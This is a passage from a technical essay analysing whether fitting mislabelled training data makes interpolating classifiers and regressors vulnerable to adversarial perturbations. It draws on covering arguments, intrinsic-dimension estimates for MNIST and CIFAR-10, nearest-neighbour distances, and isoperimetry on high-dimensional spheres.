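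Their Proposition 6 shows how much the location of label errors can matter. The inputs lie on a line, in separate intervals of length 1/2 with equal gaps between them. Half of the probability is spread evenly over A common intervals, and the other half over B rare ones, with B much larger than A. The true label is 0 everywhere. One training set has uniform label noise at rate η. The other has noise at rate 2η in the rare intervals and none in the common ones, so its overall rate is also η. When each training set has on the order of A/(ρη) examples, up to a logarithmic factor, every model that interpolates the first set has an adversarial risk of at least 1/8. For the second set, some interpolating model has an adversarial risk of only about A/B, again up to a logarithmic factor.

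For example, with 8 common intervals, a million rare ones, ρ = 0.1, η = 0.1 and 50,000 samples, uniform noise puts about 2,500 wrong labels in the common intervals. If each common interval is divided into five pieces of length 0.1, each of the 40 pieces contains about 60 wrong labels. Practically every common input is therefore vulnerable, and every interpolating model has an adversarial risk of at least about 50%. If the noise falls only on the rare intervals, there are again about 5,000 wrong labels in total, but each exposes at most 40% of one interval whose probability is one in two million, so the isolated-point interpolator's risk is at most 0.1%.

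The proposition shows only that noise in the tail *can* be harmless, because it assumes the isolated-point interpolator for the second training set. It also requires the common inputs to be dense enough for the covering argument to apply to the first. If CIFAR-10 images are too sparse for that, an isolated-point interpolator could fit uniform noise harmlessly too, and the proposition would not explain why the ResNet34 handled the two kinds of noise so differently. The explanation would then need a further, plausible assumption about inductive bias, that a network does more damage by fitting a wrong label in a crowded region than in an empty one.

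The experiment also allows a different explanation. People tend to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, whereas under uniform noise a cat is as likely to be labeled a truck as a dog. A network may need to distort its function less to fit a confusion between similar classes. One could separate the two explanations by keeping the same pattern of confusions between classes but assigning the wrong labels to randomly chosen images. If that noise were as harmless as the human errors, the position of those errors in the tail would not explain why they are harmless.

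Unevenly placed errors might help the covering argument by covering more of the data with fewer wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal compared uniform noise with the worst case, in which an adversary inserts ηm mislabelled points wherever they do most harm. They proved that uniform noise guarantees at least half of the adversary's risk if the attack radius is doubled and the training set is larger by a factor of about log m, provided that the adversary's risk is not close to zero. Doubling the radius is a large concession in high dimensions, because it multiplies the volume of every ball by 2ᵈ. Human errors, however, seem to differ from uniform noise in a way that raises the threshold. If only 1% of the labels are wrong where most of the data lie, against 9% overall, the threshold is nine times the value calculated from the overall rate.

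If 4,500 human labelling errors add almost nothing to a network's adversarial error on CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images already in the original data probably add little either. Most of the vulnerability of a network trained on the original labels must then have some other cause. The substantial label-noise effect that remains to be explained is that of uniform noise on trained networks, at training-set sizes where the covering argument gives no guarantee.

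## Could a better proof lower the number for every interpolating model?

The covering argument guarantees nothing about image-sized inputs at 50,000 samples. No better proof could give a guarantee for every interpolating model at that size, because Paleka and Sanyal constructed an input distribution and an interpolating model that stays robust on it at far larger training-set sizes. A sharper proof could still lower the guarantee threshold by many orders of magnitude, but the threshold would remain exponential in d.

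### An interpolating model that stays robust

Let the inputs be uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and measure attacks in the Euclidean norm. The true label is 1 where the first coordinate x₁ exceeds 1/2, and 0 elsewhere. Proposition 4 of Paleka and Sanyal applies to any attack radius ρ below 1/4 and any noise rate below 100%. It shows that, with high probability, some model interpolates 1.01ᵈ noisy samples and has an adversarial risk that tends to zero as d grows. This model, the isolated-point interpolator, gives the training label at each training point and the true label everywhere else.

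An input x can be vulnerable for only two reasons. Either a mislabelled training point lies within ρ of it, or the boundary at x₁ = 1/2 does. Therefore

R_ρ(f) ≤ m · Pr[‖x − z‖ ≤ ρ] + Pr[x₁ ≥ 1/2 − ρ],

where z is a training point. The first term is generous to the attacker, since it treats all m training points as mislabelled and ignores overlaps between their balls.

On the unit sphere, ‖x − z‖² = 2 − 2⟨x, z⟩, so x is within ρ of z exactly when the inner product ⟨x, z⟩ is at least 1 − ρ²/2. The sphere looks the same from every direction, so we can rotate it until z points along the first axis, and ⟨x, z⟩ becomes x₁. The bound is then

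R_ρ(f) ≤ m · Pr[x₁ ≥ 1 − ρ²/2] + Pr[x₁ ≥ 1/2 − ρ].

Each probability is the share of the sphere that lies in a cap, and this share is tiny in high dimensions. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√d, or 1/28 when d = 784. Since ρ is below 1/4, both cut-offs are above 1/4, which is about seven times the typical size. Paleka and Sanyal bound the probability of x₁ ≥ 1/4 by exp(−d/40). Their derivation does not quite give the constant 40, but the standard bound for caps gives exp(−d/32), which is smaller. The number of samples, 1.01ᵈ, is below exp(d/80), so the adversarial risk is at most exp(−d/80) + exp(−d/40).

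No theorem can therefore guarantee a large adversarial risk for every interpolating model on every distribution from a number of samples polynomial in d.

### How far the counterexample reaches

As stated, the proposition is too weak for MNIST. With d = 784, 1.01ᵈ is about 2,400, far fewer than 50,000, though with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions it is about 19 trillion. The MNIST number is small because the estimate of the cap is crude. A direct estimate, which Paleka and Sanyal do not make, gives a much larger one.

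The inputs within ρ = 1/4 of a training point form a cap whose rim has radius ρ√(1 − ρ²/4), or about 0.248. The cap is flatter than a hemisphere with the same rim, so its area is smaller. Its share of the sphere is therefore less than half of 0.248⁷⁸³, which is below 10⁻⁴⁷⁴. Even if all 50,000 labels were wrong, they would expose less than 10⁻⁴⁶⁹ of the inputs. The boundary between the classes exposes more, but still less than 10⁻¹¹.

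The same calculation shows how much a better proof could achieve on this distribution. Every ball of radius ρ around a point of the sphere has the same probability p. A given sample lands within ρ of a given input and receives a wrong label with probability ηp, so all m samples fail to expose that input with probability (1 − ηp)ᵐ. Apart from inputs near the class boundary, the expected adversarial risk of any interpolating model is at least

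1 − (1 − ηp)ᵐ,

and the isolated-point interpolator attains this value. At η = 0.1, it reaches one half at about 10⁴⁷⁷ samples. The general theorem needs more samples than there are balls of radius 1/8 in a cover of the sphere, which is more than 10⁷⁰⁷. A proof designed for the sphere could thus lower the threshold by 230 orders of magnitude, and no proof could lower it much further.

Another weakness of Proposition 4 is that, in 784 dimensions, the class with label 1 has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰. No realistic training set would contain an example of it, and a model that always outputs 0 would be nearly perfect. Moving the boundary to x₁ = 0 would balance the classes, but the example would no longer work, because nearly all inputs lie within 1/4 of that boundary and even the true labelling would have an adversarial risk close to 1.

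The boundary term disappears if half of the inputs lie on each of two unit spheres whose centres are 4 apart, and each sphere has its own class. The nearest points of the spheres are then 2 apart, so an attacker with ρ below 1 cannot reach the midpoint between them. Each wrong label exposes only a cap on its own sphere. Even at ρ = 0.9, 50,000 wrong labels expose less than 10⁻⁶⁹ of the inputs. The experiments on images used the maximum norm, but the uniform cube gives the same answer for that norm, as calculated earlier.

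No network changes its answer only at single points, but these examples also work with a model whose score changes gradually. Among 50,000 random points on the two spheres, the closest pair is typically about 1.25 apart, which leaves room to surround each mislabelled point with a bump of radius 0.6 in which the score moves gradually from the wrong label to the right one. The resulting function fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope anywhere, below 2. It gives the wrong answer within 0.3 of each mislabelled point, so an attacker with ρ = 1/4 can exploit inputs up to 0.55 away. These inputs still make up less than 10⁻²¹² of the total.

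A theorem about smoothness agrees. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, consider functions that fit m noisy responses in the unit ball more closely than the noise level. They prove that the Lipschitz constant of any such function is at least of order m^(1/d), for any input distribution and any kind of model. With 50,000 samples in 784 dimensions, m^(1/d) is 1.014, and it reaches 10 only at 10⁷⁸⁴ samples. The theorem rules out a bounded Lipschitz constant only when m grows faster than every fixed exponential in d. (A smooth fit may also require a large network: *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) implies at least on the order of md parameters for data like these.)

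Wu and colleagues suggest that discarding some samples or adding coordinates may improve robustness when a data set is very large for its dimension. Either step weakens their lower bound, but weakening the bound does not make a trained model smoother.

### Wrong labels that an adversary chooses

On the uniform sphere, an adversary who chose which labels to corrupt could not do serious damage with fewer samples than uniform noise needs. Each wrong label exposes the same share of inputs wherever it is, so 50,000 of them expose less than 10⁻⁴⁶⁹ of all inputs.

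For other distributions, Theorem 5 of Paleka and Sanyal, the comparison with a worst-case adversary mentioned earlier, limits the advantage. Call that adversary the poisoner, and let R be the share of inputs within ρ of one of the poisoner's ηm mislabelled points when the poisoner places them as well as possible. The formal version counts only this share and sets class boundaries aside. Now draw T samples at random instead and flip each label with probability η. If

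T = (2m/R) · (log(ηm) + log(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least R/2 of the inputs lie within 2ρ of a mislabelled point. For example, suppose that m = 50,000, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and that the poisoner exposes 80% of the inputs. Then uniform noise exposes at least 40% at twice the radius, once there are about 1.4 million samples.

The proof reuses the heavy-ball lemma. The poisoner's points are the centres of ηm balls of radius ρ. The heavy balls, those with probability at least R/(2ηm), together contain at least half of the exposed inputs. With T samples, every heavy ball probably contains a random wrong label. But that label may land near the edge of its ball, and inputs on the far side are then almost 2ρ away from it.

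For some distributions, malicious wrong labels do far more damage than random ones at the same radius, and doubling the radius hides this difference. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere of radius ρ in 784 dimensions, except for one in a billion that lies at the centre, and the true label is always 0. With radius ρ, a poisoner who puts one wrong label at the centre exposes every input. A wrong label on the sphere exposes only about 10⁻⁵⁰ of it, so 50,000 random wrong labels expose less than 10⁻⁴⁵, unless one falls at the centre. With radius 2ρ, any wrong label exposes every input. At a fixed radius, choosing where to put the wrong labels can therefore matter enormously if the data have a central point from which the attacker can reach everything else. Otherwise, the theorem implies that the poisoner gains little by choosing.

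Paleka and Sanyal cite a 2022 study of trained networks by Lu and colleagues, which found that malicious poisoning hurt test accuracy on some data sets about as much as uniform noise did. That study measured ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't establish how poisoning affects adversarial risk.

### The best adversarial risk in regression

For regression, Peng and Yang found more than a threshold in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They found the lowest adversarial risk that any interpolating method can reach, up to constant factors. As in the earlier setting, inputs are spread over the unit cube and every training response has Gaussian noise, here with variance σ². The true function has smoothness β, which roughly means it has β bounded derivatives, so a function with β = 1 has a bounded slope.

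A method that is free to smooth over the noise can achieve a worst-case adversarial risk of order

ρ^(2 min(β, 1)) + m^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The first term arises because the true function varies within the attack radius. The second is the usual error from learning a function from m noisy samples. Interpolation adds a third term, described earlier, which is the average of the largest squared noise value within the attack radius.

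The lower bound for this term follows from the case where the true function is zero everywhere. The training responses are then pure noise, and an interpolating model must reproduce them. The attacker moves x to whichever training point within reach has the largest noise value. For the upper bound, Peng and Yang take a good smoothing estimator and change its value only at the training points, which is the isolated-point interpolator again.

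The size of the added term depends on how many training points an attack ball contains, which is of order mρᵈ when d is fixed:

- While mρᵈ is small, most balls are empty, and the added term is of order mρᵈ.
- Once mρᵈ reaches order 1, a typical ball contains a training point. The added term is then at least a constant, and the risk no longer tends to zero.
- Once mρᵈ exceeds a constant times log m, the added term grows like log(mρᵈ).

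In the last case, an interpolating model does worse than a model that always predicts zero, since the true function is bounded and the noise is not.

In low dimensions, even a very weak attack can matter. For d = 1, β = 1 and m = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, attacks begin to raise the order of the risk at about ρ = 0.1 without interpolation and at about ρ = 0.00001 with it.

The paper also considers models that fit the data only approximately, missing each response by at most a tolerance t. If t is at least a suitable multiple of √(log m), the constraint doesn't raise the achievable risk, because the true function itself satisfies it. For example, the largest of 50,000 Gaussian noise values is typically about 4.4 standard deviations. If t is bounded away from zero but grows more slowly than √(log m), the constraint does raise the achievable risk. Once mρᵈ reaches order 1, the risk cannot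 fall as fast as any fixed power of 1/m, although it may still tend to zero. The full penalty above applies when t is below a constant multiple of the noise level (the proof requires a multiple below about 0.67), so it also affects models that don't fit the data exactly.

Smooth models can keep the penalty as low as models with infinitely thin spikes do, but smoothing does not remove it. A smooth model can blend the estimator into each training response over a small neighbourhood, using a continuous or differentiable function, instead of changing it at isolated points. The neighbourhood must shrink quickly as m grows. With d = 1, β = 1 and m = 1,000, its width is of order 0.00001, which makes a very sharp spike, but in high dimensions it can be much wider.

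### Simulations and a data set on cars

Peng and Yang tested the theory in one dimension, with inputs uniform on [−2, 2] and noise of variance 0.5. They compared a smoothing method, local polynomial regression, with five methods that fit the data more closely. Two of these shift the smooth fit at the training points until it comes within a set tolerance of each response. A third uses a weighted average whose weights become infinite at the training points. The last two are the nearest-neighbour rule and the two-layer network with the smallest weights that fits every response. With the true function x³ − x and 80 training points, the median losses over 100 repetitions were:

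| Method | Largest miss on training data | No attack | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | no limit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Shifted local polynomial | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Shifted local polynomial | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Infinite-weight average | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Smallest-weight network | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods are equally accurate without an attack, and the closer they fit the data, the more accuracy they lose under attack. The network's loss is three times that of the infinite-weight average, though both fit the same responses exactly. So even in one dimension, the choice of interpolating model seems to matter, as well as interpolation itself. However, the network's figures are unstable, with standard errors of 0.822 and 2.155.

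The "curse of sample size" also appeared when the training set grew from 80 to 300 points, with the true function x + cos(3x) and ρ = 0.1. The smoothing method's loss fell from 0.191 to 0.121, but the infinite-weight average's loss rose from 1.233 to 2.246. An attack interval contains on average 4 of the 80 training points, or 15 of the 300. The largest squared noise value averages about 1.2 among 4 points and 2.2 among 15, so the added term accounts for nearly all of the infinite-weight average's measured loss.

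In their example with real data, Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars. They trained it on 300 of the 392 cars in the Auto MPG data set and repeated this for 100 random splits. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, ordinary test error rose from 0.595 after 30 passes through the data to 0.681 after 1,000, while adversarial error at ρ = 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. Adversarial error was lowest after about 20 passes, before ordinary error reached its minimum. This agrees with the two-digit experiment, where early stopping also helped.

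With all the predictors, which the paper counts as seven dimensions, adversarial error was lower and rose less. Peng and Yang see this as a benefit of higher dimension, but the extra predictors also brought extra information. If the cars were spread uniformly, an attack ball would contain about 11 training cars in two dimensions and 0.003 in seven, so the added term should almost vanish in seven dimensions. The error still rose somewhat. The features of real cars are correlated, which packs the cars more densely than the uniform calculation assumes, but longer training can also make a network steeper between the training points. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

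### Does the regression theory explain fragile networks?

Peng and Yang conclude that overparameterised networks that interpolate are "fundamentally incapable" of robustness, whatever their architecture. Their Corollary 1 applies the lower bound to any network whose mean squared training error is below a constant times σ²/m. The corollary is correct, but the penalty it implies depends on the dimension.

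The added term can be calculated without unknown constants when the true function is zero and the inputs are uniform. No exact interpolator can then have a lower adversarial risk than this term, and a model that is zero except at the training points attains it. For 50,000 samples and ρ = 0.2 in the maximum norm, the values are roughly:

| Input dimensions d | Training points in an average attack ball | Added risk, in units of σ² |
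|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 17 |
| 2 | 6,480 | 15 |
| 5 | 302 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 784 | 10⁻³⁴³ | 10⁻³⁴³ |

The penalty is severe up to about ten dimensions and negligible from twenty onwards. Peng and Yang note that higher dimension can protect interpolating models because it gives the training points more room, but they do not apply this to images.

Their results apply when d stays fixed and m grows, and the constants depend on d. For uniform inputs and the maximum norm, their proof that the risk grows logarithmically requires mρᵈ to exceed 8 · 2ᵈ · log m. The factor 8 · 2ᵈ is 16 in one dimension and about 10²³⁷ in 784 dimensions. A large enough training set meets the condition for any fixed d and ρ, but 50,000 images in 784 dimensions are too few.

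At image dimensions, the ordinary learning error in their formula, m^(−2β/(2β + d)), is far larger than the penalty for interpolation. With β = 1, d = 784 and m = 50,000, this error term is 0.97, and halving it from its value at m = 1 would take about 10¹¹⁸ samples. If images were spread through the pixel cube and their labels followed an arbitrary function of bounded slope, no method could learn much from 50,000 of them, with or without an attacker. Networks do learn to classify images from that many examples, so real images and their labels must have structure that this model leaves out. If that structure confined the images to about ten dimensions, the attack balls could contain training points again, and fitting the noise could raise adversarial risk as much as the theory predicts.

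## Are real data low-dimensional or clustered enough to explain the experiments?

Real images occupy a tiny part of the pixel cube. If that part is small or clustered enough, then with 50,000 training images, most inputs could be within the perturbation radius of a mislabeled one, and the covering argument would explain the experiments. Published measurements rule this out for most CIFAR-10 images and make it unlikely for MNIST.

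### Covering only a dense region

In Theorem 2, a smaller region C usually needs fewer balls, but the adversarial risk it guarantees, μ(C)/4, is also smaller. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this trade-off with a mixture. A share 1 − r of the inputs is uniform on the unit cube, and the remaining share r < 1/2 is uniform on a small cube of side ρ in one corner.

In the maximum norm, a single ball of radius ρ/2 covers the small cube. Taking that cube as C gives N = 1 and μ(C) ≥ r, so the theorem guarantees an adversarial risk of r/4 from

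m ≥ (8 / (rη)) · log(2/δ)

samples. For a fixed r this is of order 1/η, whatever the dimension. With r = 0.2, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 1,476 samples guarantee a risk of 5%, against the 10⁵⁵³ or so needed to guarantee 25% on the whole 784-dimensional cube at ρ = 0.2.

The true risk in this example can be higher than 5%. If all inputs in the small cube have the same true label, a single wrong label there makes every input in the cube vulnerable. With about 150 samples, the probability of at least one such label is 95%, and the risk is then at least 20%. But in high dimensions the other 80% of the inputs are as sparse as before. The isolated-point interpolator's risk therefore stays at about 20% for any realistic training set, so no choice of region could guarantee a higher risk.

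In general, the best region for a target risk s is the one that solves Paleka and Sanyal's equation 8:

minimise N(C) · log N(C) / μ(C) over regions C with μ(C) ≥ 4s.

This expression leaves out the theorem's constants, so it is zero when N = 1 even though the theorem still requires samples. Replacing log N with log(2N/δ) fixes this. Paleka and Sanyal say it is unknown whether this problem can be solved efficiently in general, and they do not solve it for any real data set. They still conclude that real data need far fewer samples than the full cube does.

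"Far fewer" samples could still mean far more than 50,000. With 50,000 samples, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only if N · log(40N) is at most 625 · μ(C). So even if the region C holds all the data, the theorem applies only if 77 or fewer balls can cover it.

### How many dimensions do images have?

Paleka and Sanyal point out that if the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the number of Euclidean balls needed to cover them depends on k, not d. In the maximum norm, a standard volume argument similarly shows that (1 + 4/ρ)ᵏ balls are enough to cover any flat k-dimensional slice of the unit cube. At ρ = 0.2 this is 21ᵏ balls, though a slice parallel to k of the axes needs only 5ᵏ.

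Images more plausibly lie near a curved surface. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on that surface. It determines how fast N grows as ρ shrinks, but not N itself. For example, a long, winding thread has one dimension but can pass close to every point of the cube, so covering it may take a great many balls.

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring data points. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its proofs that data on a smooth k-dimensional surface have a density bounded above and below. The probability of a small ball of radius t is then roughly proportional to tᵏ, so doubling the radius captures about 2ᵏ times as many neighbours. In 13 dimensions, the twentieth-nearest neighbour is only about 26% farther away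 than the nearest. An estimator infers k from such ratios.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they used. They checked the method on artificial images from a generative network with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten. That check is little evidence of accuracy in higher dimensions, where distance-based methods tend to underestimate because the neighbours are so far away that they span a sizeable part of the data. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, combined distances with the angles between neighbours and calibrated both against simulated data. They estimated about 20 dimensions for the digit 3, 14 for the digit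 7, and 16 to 34 for CIFAR-10 birds and cats.

Estimates from diffusion models are much higher. A diffusion model learns which way to move a noisy image to make it resemble the data. Close to the surface on which the data lie, these moves are perpendicular to the surface, so the dimension is the number of directions they don't cover. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and says an earlier neighbour-based method gave severe underestimates. But *FiGuRO* (2026) found that diffusion-based estimates were inflated when the added noise was small, and warns that using a network too simple for the data also raises them.

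Some of this disagreement may be about scale. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives a diffusion-based estimate of 97 dimensions for MNIST at its normal size of 28 × 28 pixels, but about 30 after shrinking the images to 12 × 12. Shrinking removes fine detail, which evidently accounts for many of the dimensions. For the covering argument, only variation larger than about ρ matters, because smaller variation fits inside a ball, so the lower estimates may be the relevant ones for MNIST at ρ = 0.2. For CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.004, which is about one brightness step, almost all detail matters.

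The table shows what these estimates would imply if the images filled a k-dimensional unit cube evenly, again with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The attack radii are 0.2 for MNIST and 0.004 for CIFAR-10.

| Data | Estimated k | Source of estimate | Balls needed, N | Guarantee threshold, in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | Pope and colleagues, lowest | 78,125 | about 93 million |
| MNIST | 13 | Pope and colleagues, highest | about 1.2 billion | about 2.4 trillion |
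| MNIST, digit 3 | 20 | Huang and colleagues | about 10¹⁴ | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 66 | diffusion model | about 10⁴⁶ | about 10⁵⁰ |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | Pope and colleagues, lowest | about 10³¹ | about 10³⁵ |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | Pope and colleagues, highest | about 2 × 10⁶² | about 3 × 10⁶⁶ |
| CIFAR-10, birds | 34 | Huang and colleagues, highest | about 3 × 10⁸¹ | about 5 × 10⁸⁵ |

Low dimension lowers the threshold by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but even the smallest value in the table is nearly 2,000 times the size of the training set.

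Real images may vary less in some directions than a unit cube does, which would reduce N. But by the earlier count of corners, covering a k-dimensional cube even slightly wider than one ball takes at least 2ᵏ balls. That is 128 for k = 7 and 8,192 for k = 13, both above the limit of 77. A 13-dimensional box could stay within the limit only if its width were at most ρ in at least seven directions.

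### What the CIFAR-10 curves imply about dimension

Paleka and Sanyal based their inference that CIFAR-10 would need fewer than two dimensions on the two points where DenseNet121's adversarial error reached 80%: η = 0.7 with ρ = 0.001, and η = 0.1 with ρ = 0.004.

Suppose a ball of radius ρ around an input x has probability A(x)ρᵏ, where A(x) depends on how dense the data are near x. An isolated-point interpolator on m samples leaves x unexposed with probability

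(1 − ηA(x)ρᵏ)ᵐ.

For a fixed m, this depends on the noise rate and the radius only through the product ηρᵏ. If the same risk occurs at both points, the products should be equal:

0.7 × 0.001ᵏ = 0.1 × 0.004ᵏ, so 4ᵏ = 7 and k ≈ 1.4.

The published estimates of dimension for CIFAR-10 are far higher. With k = 13, quadrupling the radius would multiply the probability of each ball by 67 million. In a training set of 50,000, matching the effect of η = 0.7 at ρ = 0.001 would then take less than a thousandth of one wrong label at ρ = 0.004. The measured error depends far less on the radius than covering in 13 dimensions would predict.

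The calculation lets A(x) vary from place to place, so images need not be spread evenly, but it assumes a single dimension k throughout the data and at both radii. Data in very tight clusters would break this assumption. If every cluster were narrower than 0.001, widening the attack to 0.004 would expose nothing new, and the apparent k would be zero. Tight clusters could therefore produce a low k in data that are not low-dimensional.

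The values come from a plot, so they are imprecise, but plausible reading errors change k only slightly. If the noise rate at the larger radius were 0.05 instead of 0.1, k would be 1.9. To get k = 13 from a sevenfold difference in noise, the two radii would have to differ by only 16%.

More seriously, Paleka and Sanyal do not subtract the adversarial error of networks trained without added noise. A wider attack succeeds more often on these networks too, so subtracting this baseline removes more at ρ = 0.004 than at ρ = 0.001. For example, if the baseline error were 10% at the smaller radius and 60% at the larger, and wrong labels exposed inputs independently of it, the noise would have to expose 78% of the remaining inputs at the smaller radius but only 50% at the larger. That would lower k to about 0.8. The correction makes the covering explanation less plausible.

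Ordinary test error, which is probably high at η = 0.7, has the opposite effect and raises k. Covering does not account for this error, so removing it leaves less for covering to explain at ρ = 0.001. In the extreme case, covering contributes nothing at that point, and the two points no longer determine k. We can then conclude only that if CIFAR-10 has a single dimension of 13 or more, covering can account for at most one of the two measurements.

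### Is there a mislabelled image within reach?

One can test the covering argument directly, without estimating a dimension or training a network, by measuring the distance from each test image to the nearest mislabeled training image of the same true class. The share of test images for which this distance is at most ρ estimates the adversarial risk that every interpolating model must have because of wrong labels. If c training images of the same class lie within ρ of a test image, and a share q of training labels is wrong at random, then at least one of those c images is mislabeled with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᶜ.

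Most published measurements concern distances between classes instead. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance in the maximum norm was 0.812 for MNIST and 0.220 for CIFAR-10, compared with typical attack radii of 0.1 and 0.031. *OCCAM* (2024) also reports gaps between classes in Tiny ImageNet.

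Class boundaries therefore do not force these test images to be vulnerable. Yang and colleagues prove that if different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has zero adversarial risk for attacks up to r. This classifier assigns each point to the class with the nearest member, which works because an input moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other.

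Yang and colleagues compared labels as given, so a training cat mislabelled as a dog counts as a dog. If a correctly labelled test cat were close to that image, the smallest distance they measured would be correspondingly small. The training images already mislabelled in CIFAR-10 are therefore all at least 0.220 from every correctly labelled test image of the same true class, an implication that Yang and colleagues do not discuss. Fitting those errors need not make any correctly labelled image in this test set vulnerable to an attack of 0.031.

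Injected noise is different because it can put a wrong label on any training image, including one very close to a test image of the same class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) classifies each CIFAR-10 test image by its nearest training image in the maximum norm and reports a figure of 81.77%. The paper's table labels this column as accuracy, but its text treats the figures as error rates. They must be error rates, because the CIFAR-100 figure is 95.47%. If that were accuracy, comparing raw pixels would beat the 93.51% that Pope and colleagues list as the best result for any method.

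For about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest training image has a different label. By Yang and colleagues' measurement, that image is at least 0.220 away, so no training image is closer than 0.220. For any ρ below 0.220, an isolated-point interpolator would therefore have an adversarial risk of at most about 18% on the test set, even if every training label were wrong.

DenseNet121 had an adversarial error of 80% at ρ = 0.004 with η = 0.1. The attack must therefore have succeeded on at least 62% of test images with no training image within reach. (Networks often also train on shifted and mirrored copies of images, which would put some extra points within reach.) Attributing the remaining 18% to covering is generous, because it treats every nearby training image as mislabelled. If each of those test images had one training image of its class within reach, and 9% of labels were wrong,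 covering would expose fewer than 2% of test images.

This bound also limits how well clustering can explain the experiments. If most CIFAR-10 images belonged to clusters narrower than the attack radius, as in the mixture example, most test images would have a training image within ρ. At least 82% do not, so tight clusters can hold at most a small minority of the data, such as near-duplicate photographs.

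Clusters wider than the attack radius do not help explain the experiments either. Paleka and Sanyal plotted distances within and between CIFAR-10 classes, and judged that images of different classes are not much farther apart than images of the same class. They took this as evidence that CIFAR-10 does not meet the condition in Sanyal and colleagues' theorem that each ball contain a single class. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that the classes are well separated, because the classes are far apart compared with a typical attack but not compared with the spacing between images. A ball of radius 0.1 contains only one class but usually at most one image, and a ball large enough to hold many images will often contain several classes.

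A much larger data set would eventually fill the gaps. If distances to the nearest training image shrink as m^(−1/k) with k = 13, reducing them from 0.220 to 0.031 would take about 10¹⁶ images, and reducing them to 0.004 would take about 10²⁷. These figures are for the nearest training image, whether or not its label is correct. If 10% of the labels were wrong, it would take about ten times as many images to bring the nearest mislabeled one that close.

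The published distances are less conclusive for MNIST. By the same reasoning, Park and colleagues' error rate of 21.08% shows that about a fifth of MNIST test images have no training image within 0.812. The others might have one within 0.2, but this seems unlikely for most of them. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes maximum-norm distances between images as nearly always close to 1. Even two handwritten 3s that look almost identical can be this far apart, because moving one stroke a pixel to the left changes some pixel from black to white. Nearest neighbours are closer than typical pairs, however, so only the direct test would show how many MNIST images a wrong label can expose at ρ = 0.2.

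## Can a small ordinary error rate produce large adversarial risk without dense sampling?

A small ordinary error rate can produce large adversarial risk without dense sampling on a high-dimensional sphere. The isolated-point interpolator stays robust because its errors occupy no volume, but a more natural model also makes mistakes in a region around each mislabelled training point. If these regions together contain even 1% of the inputs, most other inputs lie close to one of them, even when every training point is far away. This requires only about a thousand samples, but it also requires concentration of measure, a geometric property that MNIST and CIFAR-10 seem to lack for the attacks in the experiments.

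### How an error region grows on a sphere

Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions and all have true label 0. Let E be the region where the model outputs 1. The probability of E, α, is the model's ordinary test error. The attacker succeeds on every input within ρ of E, so the adversarial risk is the probability of E enlarged by ρ in every direction.

The isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest value this probability can take. Of all regions of the sphere with probability α, a spherical cap gains the least probability when enlarged by a given distance, just as a circle has the shortest boundary of all plane figures with a given area. So the adversarial risk is at least the probability of the enlarged cap, whatever the shape of E.

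Even a cap grows quickly when d is large. The first coordinate x₁ of a random input is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d, or 1/28 for d = 784. A cap that holds 1% of the inputs therefore starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at x₁ = 2.33/28 = 0.083. An attacker with ρ = 0.083 can move any input from the equator to the edge of the cap, so at least half of all inputs are vulnerable. Another 0.083 extends the reach to 2.33 standard deviations below the equator, which covers about 99% of inputs. For small ρ, the general formula is approximately

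R_ρ(f) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ρ√d),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For d = 784, the radii are:

| Ordinary error α | Radius that exposes at least half of inputs | Radius that exposes at least 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.046 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.083 | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| one in a million | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.71 | 0.79 |

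Two random points on a unit sphere are typically about √2 apart (*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, 2018), so a distance of 0.083 is short, about 6% of that. Cutting the error from 1% to one in a million only doubles the radius at which half of the inputs become vulnerable. On this distribution, a model could overfit with no visible loss of test accuracy and still be easy to attack.

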